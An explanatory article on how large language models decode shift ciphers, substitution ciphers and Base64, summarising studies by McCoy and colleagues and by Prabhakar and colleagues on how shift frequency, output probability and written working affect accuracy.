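# How well language models decode shift ciphers, substitution ciphers and Base64

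## The ciphers, and what decoding asks of a language model

A cipher is a rule for rewriting a message so that a casual reader cannot understand it. The original message is the plaintext, the rewritten message is the ciphertext, and decoding means recovering the plaintext from the ciphertext. People have used simple letter ciphers since antiquity, and a short computer program can decode any of them without error, given the key. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a less obvious tool for decoding. They learn from an enormous sample of internet writing to predict the next piece of text, and much of their skill with ciphers comes from the examples of ciphers in that sample.

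Language models' skill at decoding ciphers is uneven. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on messages in each of the 25 possible letter shifts. The model decoded at least half of the messages correctly at three shifts and under 3% at each of the others. The arithmetic of the ciphers does not explain this gap. Later studies have tested other ciphers and newer models, but they also differ in how much they tell the model, whether they let it write out its working, and how they mark the answer. Scores from two studies can't be compared directly if the studies differ on any of these points.

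### Letter ciphers

Number the letters from a = 0 to z = 25. A shift cipher, or rot-k, moves every letter k places forward in the alphabet. The number k is the shift level, and it is also the key, meaning the information that fixes which variant of the cipher the sender used. If c is the number of a ciphertext letter and p the number of the plaintext letter behind it, then

p = (c − k) mod 26

where "mod 26" means that the count wraps round from a to z. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, give the example of "FDW" with a shift of 3: three steps back from each letter spell "CAT".

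ROT13 is the shift cipher with k = 13, and decoding "fgnl" shows how wrapping works. The letter f is 5, and 5 − 13 = −8; adding 26 gives 18, which is s. Similarly, g (6) gives 19, or t; n (13) gives 0, or a; and l (11) gives 24, or y. The word is "stay". Two shifts of 13 add up to 26, the length of the alphabet, so applying ROT13 twice restores the message. Puzzle forums use it to hide hints from people who don't want to see them. Because the alphabet wraps, moving k steps back lands on the same letter as moving 26 − k steps forward, so a rot-25 message can be decoded by moving each letter one step forward.

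A substitution cipher replaces each letter with a fixed other letter, and the pairing can be arbitrary. A shift cipher is the special case where every letter moves the same number of places in the alphabet. McCoy and colleagues used a keyboard cipher, a substitution cipher that replaces each letter with its right-hand neighbour on a QWERTY keyboard and wraps from the end of a row to its start, so "Hello world!" becomes "Jraap eptaf!". In the alphabet, h moves two places, e moves thirteen and o moves one, so no single subtraction can decode the message. The decoder needs the key, which is a table with an entry for every letter, and there are roughly 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys.

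Atbash, which began as a cipher for the Hebrew alphabet, is another special case. It reverses the alphabet, swapping a with z, b with y and so on, so p = 25 − c. "Stay" becomes "hgzb", and applying Atbash again turns "hgzb" back into "stay". It has no key because the mapping is fixed.

The Vigenère cipher uses a word as its key. Each letter of the key word sets the shift for one letter of the message, and the key word starts over when it runs out:

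pᵢ = (cᵢ − kᵢ) mod 26

With the key word "key" the shifts are 10, 4, 24, then 10 again. Decoding "cxyi" means subtracting 10 from c (2) to get 18, or s; 4 from x (23) to get 19, or t; 24 from y (24) to get 0, or a; and 10 from i (8) to get 24, or y, which spells "stay" again. With this key an s becomes c in first place, w in second and q in third, so the Vigenère cipher is not a substitution cipher in the sense used here. The decoder has to keep track of position as well as letters, and one miscount can make everything after it wrong.

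### Base64, and the difference between encoding and encryption

Base64 works on bytes, the 8-bit numbers in which computers store text. The procedure that Josefsson (2006), in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, set down as an internet standard takes three bytes at a time, joins them into a string of 24 bits, and cuts the string into four groups of six. Each group is a number from 0 to 63, and it picks one character from a fixed list: capital letters for 0 to 25, small letters for 26 to 51, digits for 52 to 61, then "+" and "/". The word "Man" goes through like this:

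```
Letters        M         a         n
Byte values    77        97        110
8-bit groups   01001101  01100001  01101110

6-bit groups   010011   010110   000101   101110
Values         19       22       5        46
Characters     T        W        F        u
```

A decoder reverses these steps. If the message's length in bytes is not a multiple of three, the encoder fills the last group with zero bits and adds one equals sign for each missing byte, so "Ma" becomes "TWE=" and "M" becomes "TQ==".

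Base64 encodes text in groups of three characters, turning "Man" into "TWFu". The W carries the last two bits of the M and the first four of the a, so a letter's encoding depends on its neighbours and its position in the group. Adding a space before "Man" changes the output from "TWFu" to "IE1hbg==", whereas a shift cipher would encode the letters the same way with or without the space. A model that had only memorised "TWFu" as "Man" could not use that to decode the longer string.

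Base64 is an encoding for carrying data through channels that accept only printable text. It has no key and does not keep the data secret. Josefsson warns that it makes a password hard to recognise by eye but gives it no computational protection, and that people have leaked their own passwords by posting network logs without realising this. Encryption, by contrast, depends on a key that outsiders lack. A shift cipher counts as encryption by that test, but it is weak because an outsider has only 25 keys to try. ROT13 has the form of a cipher, but its name gives away the key, so in practice it works as an encoding. A language model that recognises Base64 knows how to proceed, but if it recognises a Vigenère cipher it still has to find the key.

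### What the model knows before it starts

Researchers use "decoding" for tasks of quite different difficulty. In the simplest, the prompt gives the rule and key, and the model only has to apply them. In their standard decoding prompt, McCoy and colleagues named the cipher, explained that each letter moves 13 places forward, gave one short sentence with its translation, and then presented the message. Prabhakar and colleagues did the same with single words instead of sentences.

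Even so, prompts that state the cipher can give more or less help. McCoy and colleagues wrote three encoding prompts for the keyboard cipher. The first described the rule and worked through an example, the second also printed the rows of the keyboard, and the third listed all 26 replacements. With the first prompt, the model has to recall the keyboard layout as well as apply the rule. For a shift cipher, it similarly has to know the order of the alphabet in both directions.

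It is harder for a model to infer the rule from examples that pair ciphertexts with their plaintexts. How much an example reveals depends on the cipher. The pair "fgnl" and "stay" is enough to identify the shift in a shift cipher, because every letter differs by 13. If the cipher could be any substitution, the same pair gives four entries of the table and leaves 22 unknown. For a Vigenère cipher, it gives the first four shifts, but the model still has to guess where the key word starts over.

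In the hardest version, the model gets only the ciphertext and has to decode it using what it knows about the plaintext's language. With a shift cipher, this means trying the 25 shifts and keeping whichever result reads as English. A very short message may have more than one such result. For example, "fkhhu" is "cheer" if the shift is 3 and "jolly" if the shift is 22. A wrong answer is also harder to interpret than when the prompt states the rule and key. In that case the model either misread the prompt or applied the key badly, but here it may also have misidentified the cipher or failed to find the key. Right answers can mislead too, because a model that treated every scrambled message as ROT13 would appear able to break ciphers on a test made up of ROT13 messages.

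### Tokens and spelling

Before a language model receives text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are chunks of anything from one character to a whole word. The model receives a number for each token rather than the individual letters. Because the chunks reflect ordinary writing, common English words tend to have their own token, while ciphertext is split into smaller pieces. The ordinary news sentences that McCoy and colleagues used averaged 98.7 characters. They averaged 19.7 tokens in plain English, or about five characters per token, and 46.4 tokens in ROT13, or about two characters per token.

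Tokenization adds two steps to decoding. Before applying the rule to each letter, the model must recover the spelling of each ciphertext token. Afterward, it must assemble the results into plaintext tokens, whose boundaries fall in different places. A token's number doesn't indicate which letters the token contains, so the model can only know the spelling if it learned it in training.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether language models fail at ciphers because they cannot spell. They picked 1,000 lower-case words at random from those that form a single token, and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to list the letters of each, separated by spaces. GPT-4 got 99.9% right; its one mistake was to spell "backend" with an e in place of the a. GPT-3.5 got 99.8%, or 98.1% if 17 answers with hyphens instead of spaces are marked wrong. Poor spelling is therefore unlikely to explain why a model succeeds at one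 shift and fails at another. However, the test used whole English words, while ciphertext mostly breaks into pieces that are not words. It also had the models write the letters out, which a test of immediate decoding does not allow.

Tokenization still makes results hard to compare. Prabhakar and colleagues tested only seven-letter strings made of exactly two tokens, one of three letters and one of four, so that differences in tokenization would not affect the results. This controls how the plaintext is split, but the encoded versions can still split differently from one shift to another. The researchers also counted tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer, then gave the same strings to Anthropic's Claude 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, which use their own tokenizers.

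### Direct decoding, written working and tools

In direct decoding, the model gives the plaintext immediately, without written working or tools. The standard prompt in *Embers of Autoregression* ends with "Original text:", and the model continues from there. It must do the spelling, shifting and reassembly internally before it outputs each token of the answer.

A chain of thought is the steps a model writes before its answer. To elicit one, McCoy and colleagues included a sample message in the prompt, decoded letter by letter on numbered lines (F to S, g to t and so on), and asked the model to decode the new message the same way. Each letter the model writes becomes part of the text it reads next, so it only has to decode one letter at a time. They had also tried other layouts informally. They expected the best to be one that shifted the whole sentence one place at a time until it was decoded,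 but a letter-by-letter layout worked better. They also ran a version that asked the model to think step by step without specifying a format.

A reasoning model is a newer kind of language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. Unless the tester switches this off, a prompt that appears to test direct decoding actually tests decoding with a chain of thought.

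A model with tools can write and run a program. A few lines of code undo every cipher described above once the key is known, so the task becomes choosing the right procedure and copying the ciphertext into the program correctly. Success therefore reveals very little about what the model can decode unaided. It also depends on whether the model uses the tool at all. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model could use its own estimate of difficulty to decide when to hand a message to a program, but their small trial of September 2023 was discouraging. They asked GPT-4 to rate the difficulty, from 1 to 10, of fifteen questions it had just answered wrongly, five of them messages in rot-10, and it gave every question a 1, the easiest rating.

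### Two ways to mark an answer

Exact-match accuracy is the share of messages that the model decodes with every character right. McCoy and colleagues disregarded quotation marks around the answer and otherwise accepted no deviation. Levenshtein similarity gives partial credit. It starts from the Levenshtein distance d, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the answer into the true text, and commonly scales it by the length of the longer of the two:

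similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer text)

One of GPT-4's errors in ROT13 shows how much similarity and exact-match scores can differ. The correct plaintext was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", an odd sentence that the researchers had made by changing one letter, and GPT-4 answered with "own" instead of "owl". Correcting the answer takes one substitution in 44 characters, so its similarity is 1 − 1/44, or about 0.98, but its exact-match score is 0. Which score is fairer depends on the use. A reader who only needs the gist loses little here, but one wrong character in a password or an account number would make the answer worthless.

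Low Levenshtein similarity scores can also be misleading. GPT-4's direct answers in rot-10 were on average 68.4 edits away from the original sentences, which were about 99 characters long. That is a similarity of roughly 0.3, even though some of the answers were famous quotations unrelated to the message. Unrelated English sentences can share enough letters and spaces to reach that score, so a similarity of 0.3 is not evidence of partial decoding.

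Exact-match scores tend to fall as the text gets longer. If a model gets each letter right 99% of the time, independently of the rest, it will decode a seven-letter word perfectly in about 93% of cases (0.99⁷) and an 80-letter sentence in about 45% (0.99⁸⁰). A model's scores could therefore differ that much between the single words used by Prabhakar and colleagues and the full sentences used by McCoy and colleagues, even if its per-letter accuracy were the same on both.

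## Controlled comparison of the 25 letter shifts

Shift ciphers suit a controlled experiment because a researcher can change only the key. McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from Global Voices, an online news service, and encoded them with every shift from 1 to 25, which gave 2,500 messages. They tested the June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The prompt named the shift and showed one short example, and the models had to decode directly. The temperature was 0, so the models always picked the most likely next token. The plaintexts, prompt wording and marking stayed the same throughout, so a difference in results between two shifts must come from the shift itself or from something that changes with it, such as how the ciphertext splits into tokens. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) later extended the test to three more models in a journal article, *Embers of autoregression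 show how large language models are shaped*.

### What the models decoded

The scores below are exact-match accuracies on the 100 sentences. The second column gives the fewest places each letter must move, forward or backward, to reach the plaintext.

| Shift | Places to move | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rot-1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| rot-2 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| rot-3 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| ROT13 | 13 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
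| each of the other 21 | 1 to 12 | under 0.03 | 0.00 |

GPT-3.5 could decode some ROT13 and nothing else. GPT-4 could decode shifts of one and three places but almost never a shift of two. With 100 sentences per shift, chance could move a score by several points, far too little to explain a gap of 80 points.

Differences in tokenization are a more serious concern. The researchers checked this for ROT13 and rot-2 with a regression that controlled for sentence length, the number of tokens in the ciphertext and in the plaintext, and the probability that GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, assigned to each. The shift still clearly affected the score (p < 10⁻⁷ for GPT-4, p < 0.01 for GPT-3.5).

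GPT-4's wrong answers are often good English. In rot-8, "But this time, there may also be another reason." becomes "Jcb bpqa bqum, bpmzm uig itaw jm ivwbpmz zmiawv." GPT-4 decoded this as "Say what you, think and then be silent.", though it had decoded the same sentence perfectly from ROT13. The comma looks misplaced, but it follows the third word, as in the ciphertext, and six of the eight words match the length of the ciphertext word in the same position. GPT-4 seems to have kept much of the message's punctuation and word lengths and chosen likely words to fit them. Someone who saw only the answer would have little reason to suspect that it was wrong.

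Other wrong answers are partly correct. In rot-2, GPT-4 turned "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time" into "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time", which has seven of the eleven words right. The researchers think that words such as "cipher" and "decode" in the prompt biased the answer towards cryptography, since "decryption" is a much less likely word here than "decision". Exact-match marking gives this answer zero, the same as the rot-8 answer, so GPT-4's score of 0.02 on rot-2 gives no credit for the words it decoded correctly in answers like this.

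GPT-4 was closer to total failure on rot-10. Its ROT13 answers were on average only 3.4 edits from the correct text, about a twentieth of the distance for rot-10. It decoded one rot-10 sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, and another as a version of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog."

### How often each shift appears online

The researchers had no access to OpenAI's training data, so they counted the documents that mention each shift in C4, a large public collection of web text. They searched for "shift cipher", "Caesar cipher" and "rot" followed by any number from 1 to 25, with or without a hyphen. They also searched for "the next letter in the alphabet" and "the previous letter in the alphabet", which writers often use to describe rot-1 and rot-25.

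They then checked the results by hand and discarded documents that didn't specify a shift or had nothing to do with ciphers. For example, ROT2 is also the name of a gene, and rot-5 can mean a scheme for encoding digits. They counted each remaining document once, however often the search phrases appeared in it.

ROT13 was the most common shift, appearing about 60 times as often as rot-2 and more than 100 times as often as rot-12. Rot-1 and rot-3 were the next most common, and the other 22 shifts turned up only occasionally. Rot-1 is common because it is the simplest example for explaining the idea, rot-3 because Julius Caesar used it and many writers have followed him, and ROT13 because online forums settled on it for hiding spoilers. These three are also the only shifts that GPT-4 could decode with any reliability.

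The count measures how often people name a shift, which only approximates how often they write in it. The researchers also tried to find ciphertext directly by searching for common words in encoded form, but there were too many false matches to check. For example, moving each letter of "stop" back one place gives "rsno", which appears in C4 as an abbreviation for the Royal Scottish National Orchestra.

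### Why difficulty does not explain the scores

Moving every letter back k places decodes a shift of k for any k, so someone who could decode ROT13 that way could also decode ROT12. In that sense, all 25 shifts are equally hard.

GPT-4's scores also do not fit the explanation that larger shifts are harder because they take more counting. GPT-4 decoded rot-1 and rot-3 well, but not rot-2. It scored under 0.03 on rot-25, which needs only one step forward per letter, as little work as rot-1. If the decoder can count in either direction, ROT13 needs the most counting, yet it was the only shift that GPT-3.5 could decode at all.

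ROT13 undoes itself, so a model gets the same result whichever direction it shifts. This might make ROT13 easier than rot-12, but it can't explain why GPT-4 scored higher on rot-1 and rot-3, which lack this property.

### The argument from next-word prediction

McCoy and colleagues predicted this kind of pattern from how language models learn. A model trained to predict the next piece of text never receives a general rule for shift ciphers. It learns what it can from texts that contain them, and most of those texts involve only a few shifts.

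The argument can be put more exactly with Bayes' rule. When a model decodes, it is looking for the plaintext that is most probable given the ciphertext, and

P(plaintext | ciphertext) ∝ P(ciphertext | plaintext) × P(plaintext)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate plaintext fits the ciphertext. When the key is known, this factor should be 1 for the correct plaintext and 0 for everything else. The second factor is the output probability, which is how likely the candidate is as ordinary language. If the model got the first factor exactly right, the second would make no difference.

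A trained model can only estimate the first factor, how well a word fits the ciphertext, so wrong candidates keep a little weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" at the end of a sentence. The ciphertext spells "owl", and the model rates the fit of "own" at only 1% of the fit of "owl". Multiplying the two factors still makes "own" ten times as likely as "owl".

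A model that has seen many ROT13 examples can learn quite precisely which plaintext fits which ciphertext. With few rot-10 examples, its estimate of that fit is poor, so it relies mostly on how likely each plaintext is as ordinary language. In the extreme case, every candidate seems to fit about equally well, and the model produces text that is common in its training data. McCoy and colleagues explain the Shakespeare answer this way.

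The researchers do not claim that a model calculates the two factors separately. Bayes' rule describes the problem the model has to solve, and the model may solve it by other means. They also accept that other kinds of training could have the same effects, since any system that learns statistically is likely to do better on tasks that appeared more often in its training. The shift results are therefore stronger evidence for an effect of task frequency than for next-word prediction as its cause. Models such as GPT-4 are also trained later to follow instructions, but the researchers set this stage aside because it is much shorter.

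### The effect of a likely answer

The same argument implies that a model should do worse when the plaintext is unusual, even if the cipher stays the same. To test this, McCoy and colleagues made two altered sets of their news sentences. For the first, they used another language model, RoBERTa, to replace some words with unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length in letters and tokens. For the second, they shuffled the words of the altered sentences, leaving the first and last in place. One sentence went through these stages:

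- "Are they now building a bridge of their own?"
- "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"
- "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

All three sets were encoded in ROT13. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. The ciphertexts were about equally improbable in each set, so the difference in accuracy came from how probable the answers were.

A more targeted test changed one word in each original sentence to a similar but unexpected one, at most two edits away. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the expected sentence more often than the altered one. GPT-4 changed "chanted" to "changed", "otters" to "others" and "a very beige responsibility" to "a very big responsibility". The researchers suspect that people would often make the same corrections. Such corrections would be useful for a message with typing errors, but they are a problem when the sender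 meant the unexpected word.

GPT-4 was also much worse at writing ROT13 than at reading it. It encoded only 21% of ordinary news sentences correctly, although encoding and decoding in ROT13 are the same operation on each letter. This fits the argument, since the output is improbable text when the model encodes and ordinary English when it decodes. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of output probability, because ROT13 text takes more than twice as many tokens as the original English, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake when it encodes.

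### Pig Latin as a finer test

Shift ciphers let McCoy and colleagues compare a few very common variants with many rare ones. To study smaller differences in frequency, they used Pig Latin, a children's word game. It moves the consonants at the start of a word to the end and adds "ay", so "frogs" becomes "ogsfray", but speakers disagree about how to change words that begin with a vowel. The researchers counted how often each version appears in C4 and in the Pile, another public collection of training text, and added a version with "-say" that appears in neither.

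| Ending for words that start with a vowel | "and" becomes | Mentions in the Pile | Mentions in C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| -way | andway | 68 | 32 |
| -ay | anday | 46 | 22 |
| -yay | andyay | 26 | 12 |
| -hay | andhay | 8 | 9 |
| -say | andsay | 0 | 0 |

The five versions of Pig Latin treat most words identically, and the prompt always specified which one to use and gave an example. Even so, GPT-4 translated English sentences into the most common version with 42% accuracy and into a rare one with 23%. It sometimes mistakenly used a more common version than the one requested. For example, when told to use "-yay", GPT-4 wrote "inay", "ofay" and "artay" for "in", "of" and "art".

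The version used in the prompt made no significant difference to how well GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 decoded. The researchers suggest that removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one. This is plausible, since "andhay" still begins with "and". The graded effect of frequency therefore appeared in encoding, whereas the shift experiment tested decoding.

A bigger change did have some effect on decoding. Boar Etruscan is an invented language that works like Pig Latin but adds "uv" to every word, so "main" becomes "ainmuv" instead of "ainmay". GPT-4 was significantly better at decoding Pig Latin than Boar Etruscan. GPT-3.5 also did better on Pig Latin, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.08). The effect was again larger for encoding, where GPT-4 scored 0.39 in Pig Latin and 0.13 in Boar Etruscan.

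Output probability affected how accurately GPT-4 decoded Pig Latin. GPT-4 got 83% of sentences right when the answer was an ordinary news sentence and 28% when the answer's words were shuffled.

A sorting task provided a different test of the frequency explanation. Alphabetical order appears in C4 about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order but 32% in reverse. For numbers, descending order appears only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order, and GPT-4 performed similarly in both directions, scoring 80% and 82% respectively.

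### Weak points in the frequency explanation

McCoy and colleagues use the C4 counts as a stand-in for counts from OpenAI's training data, and they list the assumptions this requires. C4 must contain the shifts in roughly the same proportions as OpenAI's data. The search phrases must find a representative sample of the texts about shift ciphers. The shifts that people mention more often must also be the ones they illustrate with examples more often, because a model can learn little about decoding from a text that only names the cipher. The Pig Latin counts show how much the choice of source can matter. The "-way" version was the most common in both web collections, but more people used "-ay" in an earlier survey of speakers.

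For the large contrasts, these assumptions only need to hold approximately. If ROT13 is 60 times as common as rot-2 in C4, the training data would have to be very different from C4 for rot-2 to be more common. The assumptions matter more for the three common shifts, where GPT-4's scores don't follow the order of the counts. ROT13 is by far the most common of the three, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of its messages, compared with 82% for rot-1 and 76% for rot-3.

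The researchers say the reason is unclear, but suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of documents than C4 does. ROT13 is most common on forums, while rot-1 and rot-3 appear mostly in texts that explain shift ciphers. These texts usually print the plaintext next to the ciphertext, whereas someone who hides a spoiler in ROT13 has no reason to include the plaintext, so a model might learn more from one explanation than from several forum posts.

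Difficulty may also affect accuracy. GPT-4's scores on the three common shifts fall as the number of places rises from 1 to 3 to 13. A model may need enough examples to learn a shift at all, and then do better on the learned shifts that take less counting. Consistent with this, Prabhakar and colleagues found that accuracy falls with the number of steps when models write out their working. But three scores from one model are too few to settle the matter, and GPT-3.5 does not fit the pattern, since it failed completely at shifts of 1 and 3.

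The other 22 shifts do little to separate these explanations. Rot-2 is more common than rot-12 in C4, but GPT-4 scored so close to zero on both that any advantage for rot-2 would not show. The experiment therefore shows a sharp difference between common and rare shifts, but not how much a given number of extra examples improves decoding. The researchers did not train models on different amounts of cipher text, which would directly test whether frequency causes the difference.

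Long sentences and strict marking could have exaggerated the contrast, as the partly correct rot-2 answers suggest, but they are unlikely to have created it. Prabhakar and colleagues gave GPT-4 single seven-letter words with almost the same prompt, and the model still scored zero at most shifts.

McCoy and colleagues argue that rare shifts are harder for a language model to decode than common ones, not that they are impossible. Better prompts or larger models may therefore raise the scores without contradicting this claim. When they asked GPT-4 to write out its working, accuracy rose a good deal, but it still peaked at ROT13 and was higher for ROT1 and ROT3 than for ROT2. They expected a model that can run code to do well at any shift, because a program's accuracy does not depend on how common the shift is.

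This makes the claim harder to refute, because a model that decodes every shift perfectly would not count against it. It also means that a user can predict from the frequency explanation where a model that makes mistakes is likely to make them, but not how many it will make.

### Other models

For the journal article, McCoy and colleagues added Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Llama 3 and Gemini scored close to zero at every shift, although Llama 3 had a small peak at ROT13. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the frequency explanation, though they show that a model can fail even on a common cipher.

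Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, which the researchers take as a sign that it had learned a more general method than the other models. But it too had a peak at ROT13. This time they compared ROT13 with rot-12, a closer match in difficulty than rot-2, and Claude 3, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 all did significantly better on ROT13 (p < 0.01 for each). Claude 3's more general skill had reduced the effect of frequency but not removed it.

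The effect of output probability also persisted. Every model except Gemini decoded ROT13 significantly better when the answer was likely text, and Gemini scored zero regardless of the answer. For Pig Latin, the frequency of the version affected encoding in every model except Llama 3, but it significantly affected decoding only in Claude 3 and Gemini.

These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores don't show what current models can do. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) includes results for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, at a shift of 12. GPT-4o's exact-match accuracy on natural text was 0.36, 0.11 and 0.00 in three test conditions, while the other models in the comparison averaged zero in all three. The best of these scores is well above GPT-4's at the same shift, which was below 0.03. However, the two tests used different texts, and GPT-4o wrote out the letter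 replacements in at least some of its answers, so the scores are not directly comparable. The GPT-4o results also cover only one shift, so they can't show whether the gap between common and rare shifts had narrowed.

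## Experiments that let the model work step by step

When GPT-4 had to answer immediately, it could decode only three of the 25 shifts with any reliability. It may have had no method for the other 22, or one it could not carry out without writing down the steps. Prabhakar and colleagues tested this in 2024 by having models write out their working as they decoded single words. They varied the shift, the output probability and the form of the working separately, so their results also show whether larger shifts are harder when a model can write out the steps.

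### Words, prompts and models

Some of the seven-letter test strings are real words, and a great many are meaningless. The researchers scored each string by the probability GPT-2 assigned it as the next word after "The word is", including the closing quotation mark that marks the word's end. They then chose five evenly spaced log probabilities and collected 150 strings around each. The most likely group contains words such as "mariner", "shrines" and "paywall", and the least likely contains strings such as "xcbrouw" and "levjspx". GPT-4 decoded 100 strings from each group at all 25 shifts, or 12,500 items for a full run.

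Four prompts asked for different amounts of working:

| Prompt | What GPT-4 had to write | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The plaintext only | Zero at most shifts |
| Letter by letter | Each ciphertext letter with its replacement, then the word | 32% on average |
| Letters with arithmetic | Each letter's position, the subtraction and the resulting letter, then the word | Higher than letter by letter, with a peak at ROT13 |
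| Numbers only | The same subtraction on a list of numbers | Nearly perfect |

In the numbers-only version, "fgnl" becomes the list 5, 6, 13, 11. GPT-4's few failures happened mostly because it added extra steps and ran out of space. Very occasionally, it gave a number above 25.

Every message in letters has an exact counterpart in numbers. With numbers, GPT-4 could subtract the shift, wrap around at 26 and keep its place in the list whatever the shift was, so its failures with letters don't come from lacking the method or from weak arithmetic.

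The prompt that combined letters with arithmetic also had GPT-4 write out each subtraction and gave it the position of every letter in the alphabet, but accuracy still fell short. The remaining differences from the number-list task are that GPT-4 had to convert letters to positions and back, and had to join the results into a word. Words also create expectations that number lists don't. After writing S, T, A, Z, a model may answer "stay" because it is a familiar word, whereas 18, 19, 0, 25 doesn't resemble a familiar sequence.

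Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends to GPT-4 with the direct and letter-by-letter prompts. However, Llama 3.1 wrote out steps even when the prompt didn't ask for them, so its scores on the direct prompt don't measure direct decoding. The researchers attributed the unrequested steps to its training on chains of thought. The more detailed analyses cover only GPT-4.

### Four accounts of the working

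An average of 32% is too high for a model that can only recall common shifts, and too low for one that applies the rule exactly. Prabhakar and colleagues considered four accounts of how a model might decode, each with its own prediction:

| Account | How the model decodes | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic reasoning | Applies the rule without error | 100% at every shift |
| Noisy reasoning | Applies the rule, with some chance of error at each step | Falls as the number of steps rises |
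| Memorisation | Recalls the shifts that were common in training | High at ROT13, low at rare shifts |
| Probabilistic reasoning | Picks the most probable plaintext given the ciphertext | Higher for likely words than for unlikely ones |

A model can combine several of these, and GPT-4 appeared to do so. Its accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12, recovered towards 25, and had a separate peak at 13 (ROT13). It also decoded likely words much better than unlikely ones. These results rule out only pure symbolic reasoning as an explanation.

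### How small errors add up

A simple model shows why noise would produce this curve. Suppose that decoding a letter means moving through the alphabet one place at a time, and that each move is right 99% of the time. If the language model takes the shorter way round, a letter needs min(k, 26 − k) moves. Errors in any of the seven letters spoil the word, so

P(word correct) = 0.99^(7 × min(k, 26 − k))

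The 99% figure is invented to show the shape of the curve. The last column gives the result for a model that always counts backwards.

| Shift | Moves per letter, shorter way | Word correct, shorter way | Word correct, always backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| rot-1 | 1 | 93% | 93% |
| rot-3 | 3 | 81% | 81% |
| rot-12 | 12 | 43% | 43% |
| ROT13 | 13 | 40% | 40% |
| rot-20 | 6 | 66% | 24% |
| rot-25 | 1 | 93% | 17% |

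These moves don't appear in the chain of thought. GPT-4 wrote one line per letter whatever the shift, so it had to work out each plaintext letter internally. Its accuracy recovered at the highest shifts, as it would if GPT-4 could go forward through the alphabet when that is shorter than going back. When decoding directly, GPT-4 had failed at rot-25 even though each letter needs only one step forward, so the shorter route helped only when it wrote out its working.

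GPT-4's output also contains traces of the two directions. For shifts from 20 to 23, the researchers worked out how far it had moved each letter. They found one peak at the correct shift and another at 26 minus the shift, which is what moving the right distance in the wrong direction would produce. In rot-20, for example, m stands for s, six places later in the alphabet, but a model that moves six places back writes g.

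The effect of temperature is another sign of noise. A model that reasoned symbolically would give the correct letter a probability of 100%, so it would perform the same whether it always took its most likely token (temperature 0) or sometimes sampled others (temperature 1). Prabhakar and colleagues report that GPT-4's accuracy on ROT13 was 30% at temperature 0 and 0.33% at temperature 1.

If noise were the only factor, ROT13 should be the hardest shift. GPT-4's peak there is therefore the main evidence that memorisation still mattered when the model wrote out its working. But ROT13 undoes itself, so shifting a letter in the wrong direction still gives the right answer, which is not true of rot-12. This could give ROT13 some advantage over rot-12 even if it were no more common in the training data. The researchers showed this confusion of directions only for shifts from 20 to 23, so its effect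 at 12 is unknown.

### Separating the factors statistically

To test the factors together, Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a correct answer change with each factor while the others stay fixed:

log(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁ × (log probability of the ciphertext) + b₂ × (log probability of the plaintext) + b₃ × (frequency of the shift in C4) + b₄ × k + b₅ × min(k, 26 − k)

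Here P is the probability that GPT-4 decodes the word correctly. The plaintext's probability tests for probabilistic reasoning, the shift's frequency for memorisation, and the number of moves for noise. All three had significant effects (p < 10⁻¹⁵). So did k itself, which suggests that GPT-4 didn't always shift letters in the direction that needed fewer moves. The ciphertext's probability was not a significant factor. The fitted curve reproduced the main trends in GPT-4's accuracy, though not every value.

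The tiny p-values are more convincing for the effect of word probability than for the effect of shift frequency. The test had hundreds of different words but only 25 shifts, and one of those, ROT13, is far more common than the rest, so the frequency estimate depends heavily on it. The regression also has no term for the fact that ROT13 undoes itself, so any benefit from that would appear as an effect of frequency.

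### When the written letters and the final answer disagree

Better evidence for memorisation comes from cases where GPT-4's final answer didn't match its working. Prabhakar and colleagues joined up the letters from GPT-4's working and marked them separately from its final answer. Each row below covers 100 words, and "letters right" means all seven letters were correct.

| Words and shift | Letters right, answer right | Letters right, answer wrong | Letters wrong, answer right | Letters wrong, answer wrong |
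|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely words, rot-4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Likely words, ROT13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Unlikely words, rot-4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Unlikely words, ROT13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

When decoding likely words in ROT13, GPT-4 wrote at least one wrong letter in 84 cases but still gave the right answer in 55 of them. In rot-4, it recovered from such errors in 34 of 74 cases. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 could reach a ROT13 answer both through the letters it wrote out and directly from the ciphertext, and that the direct route could correct mistakes in the written steps. This is plausible, because GPT-4 could decode ROT13 directly but not rot-4.

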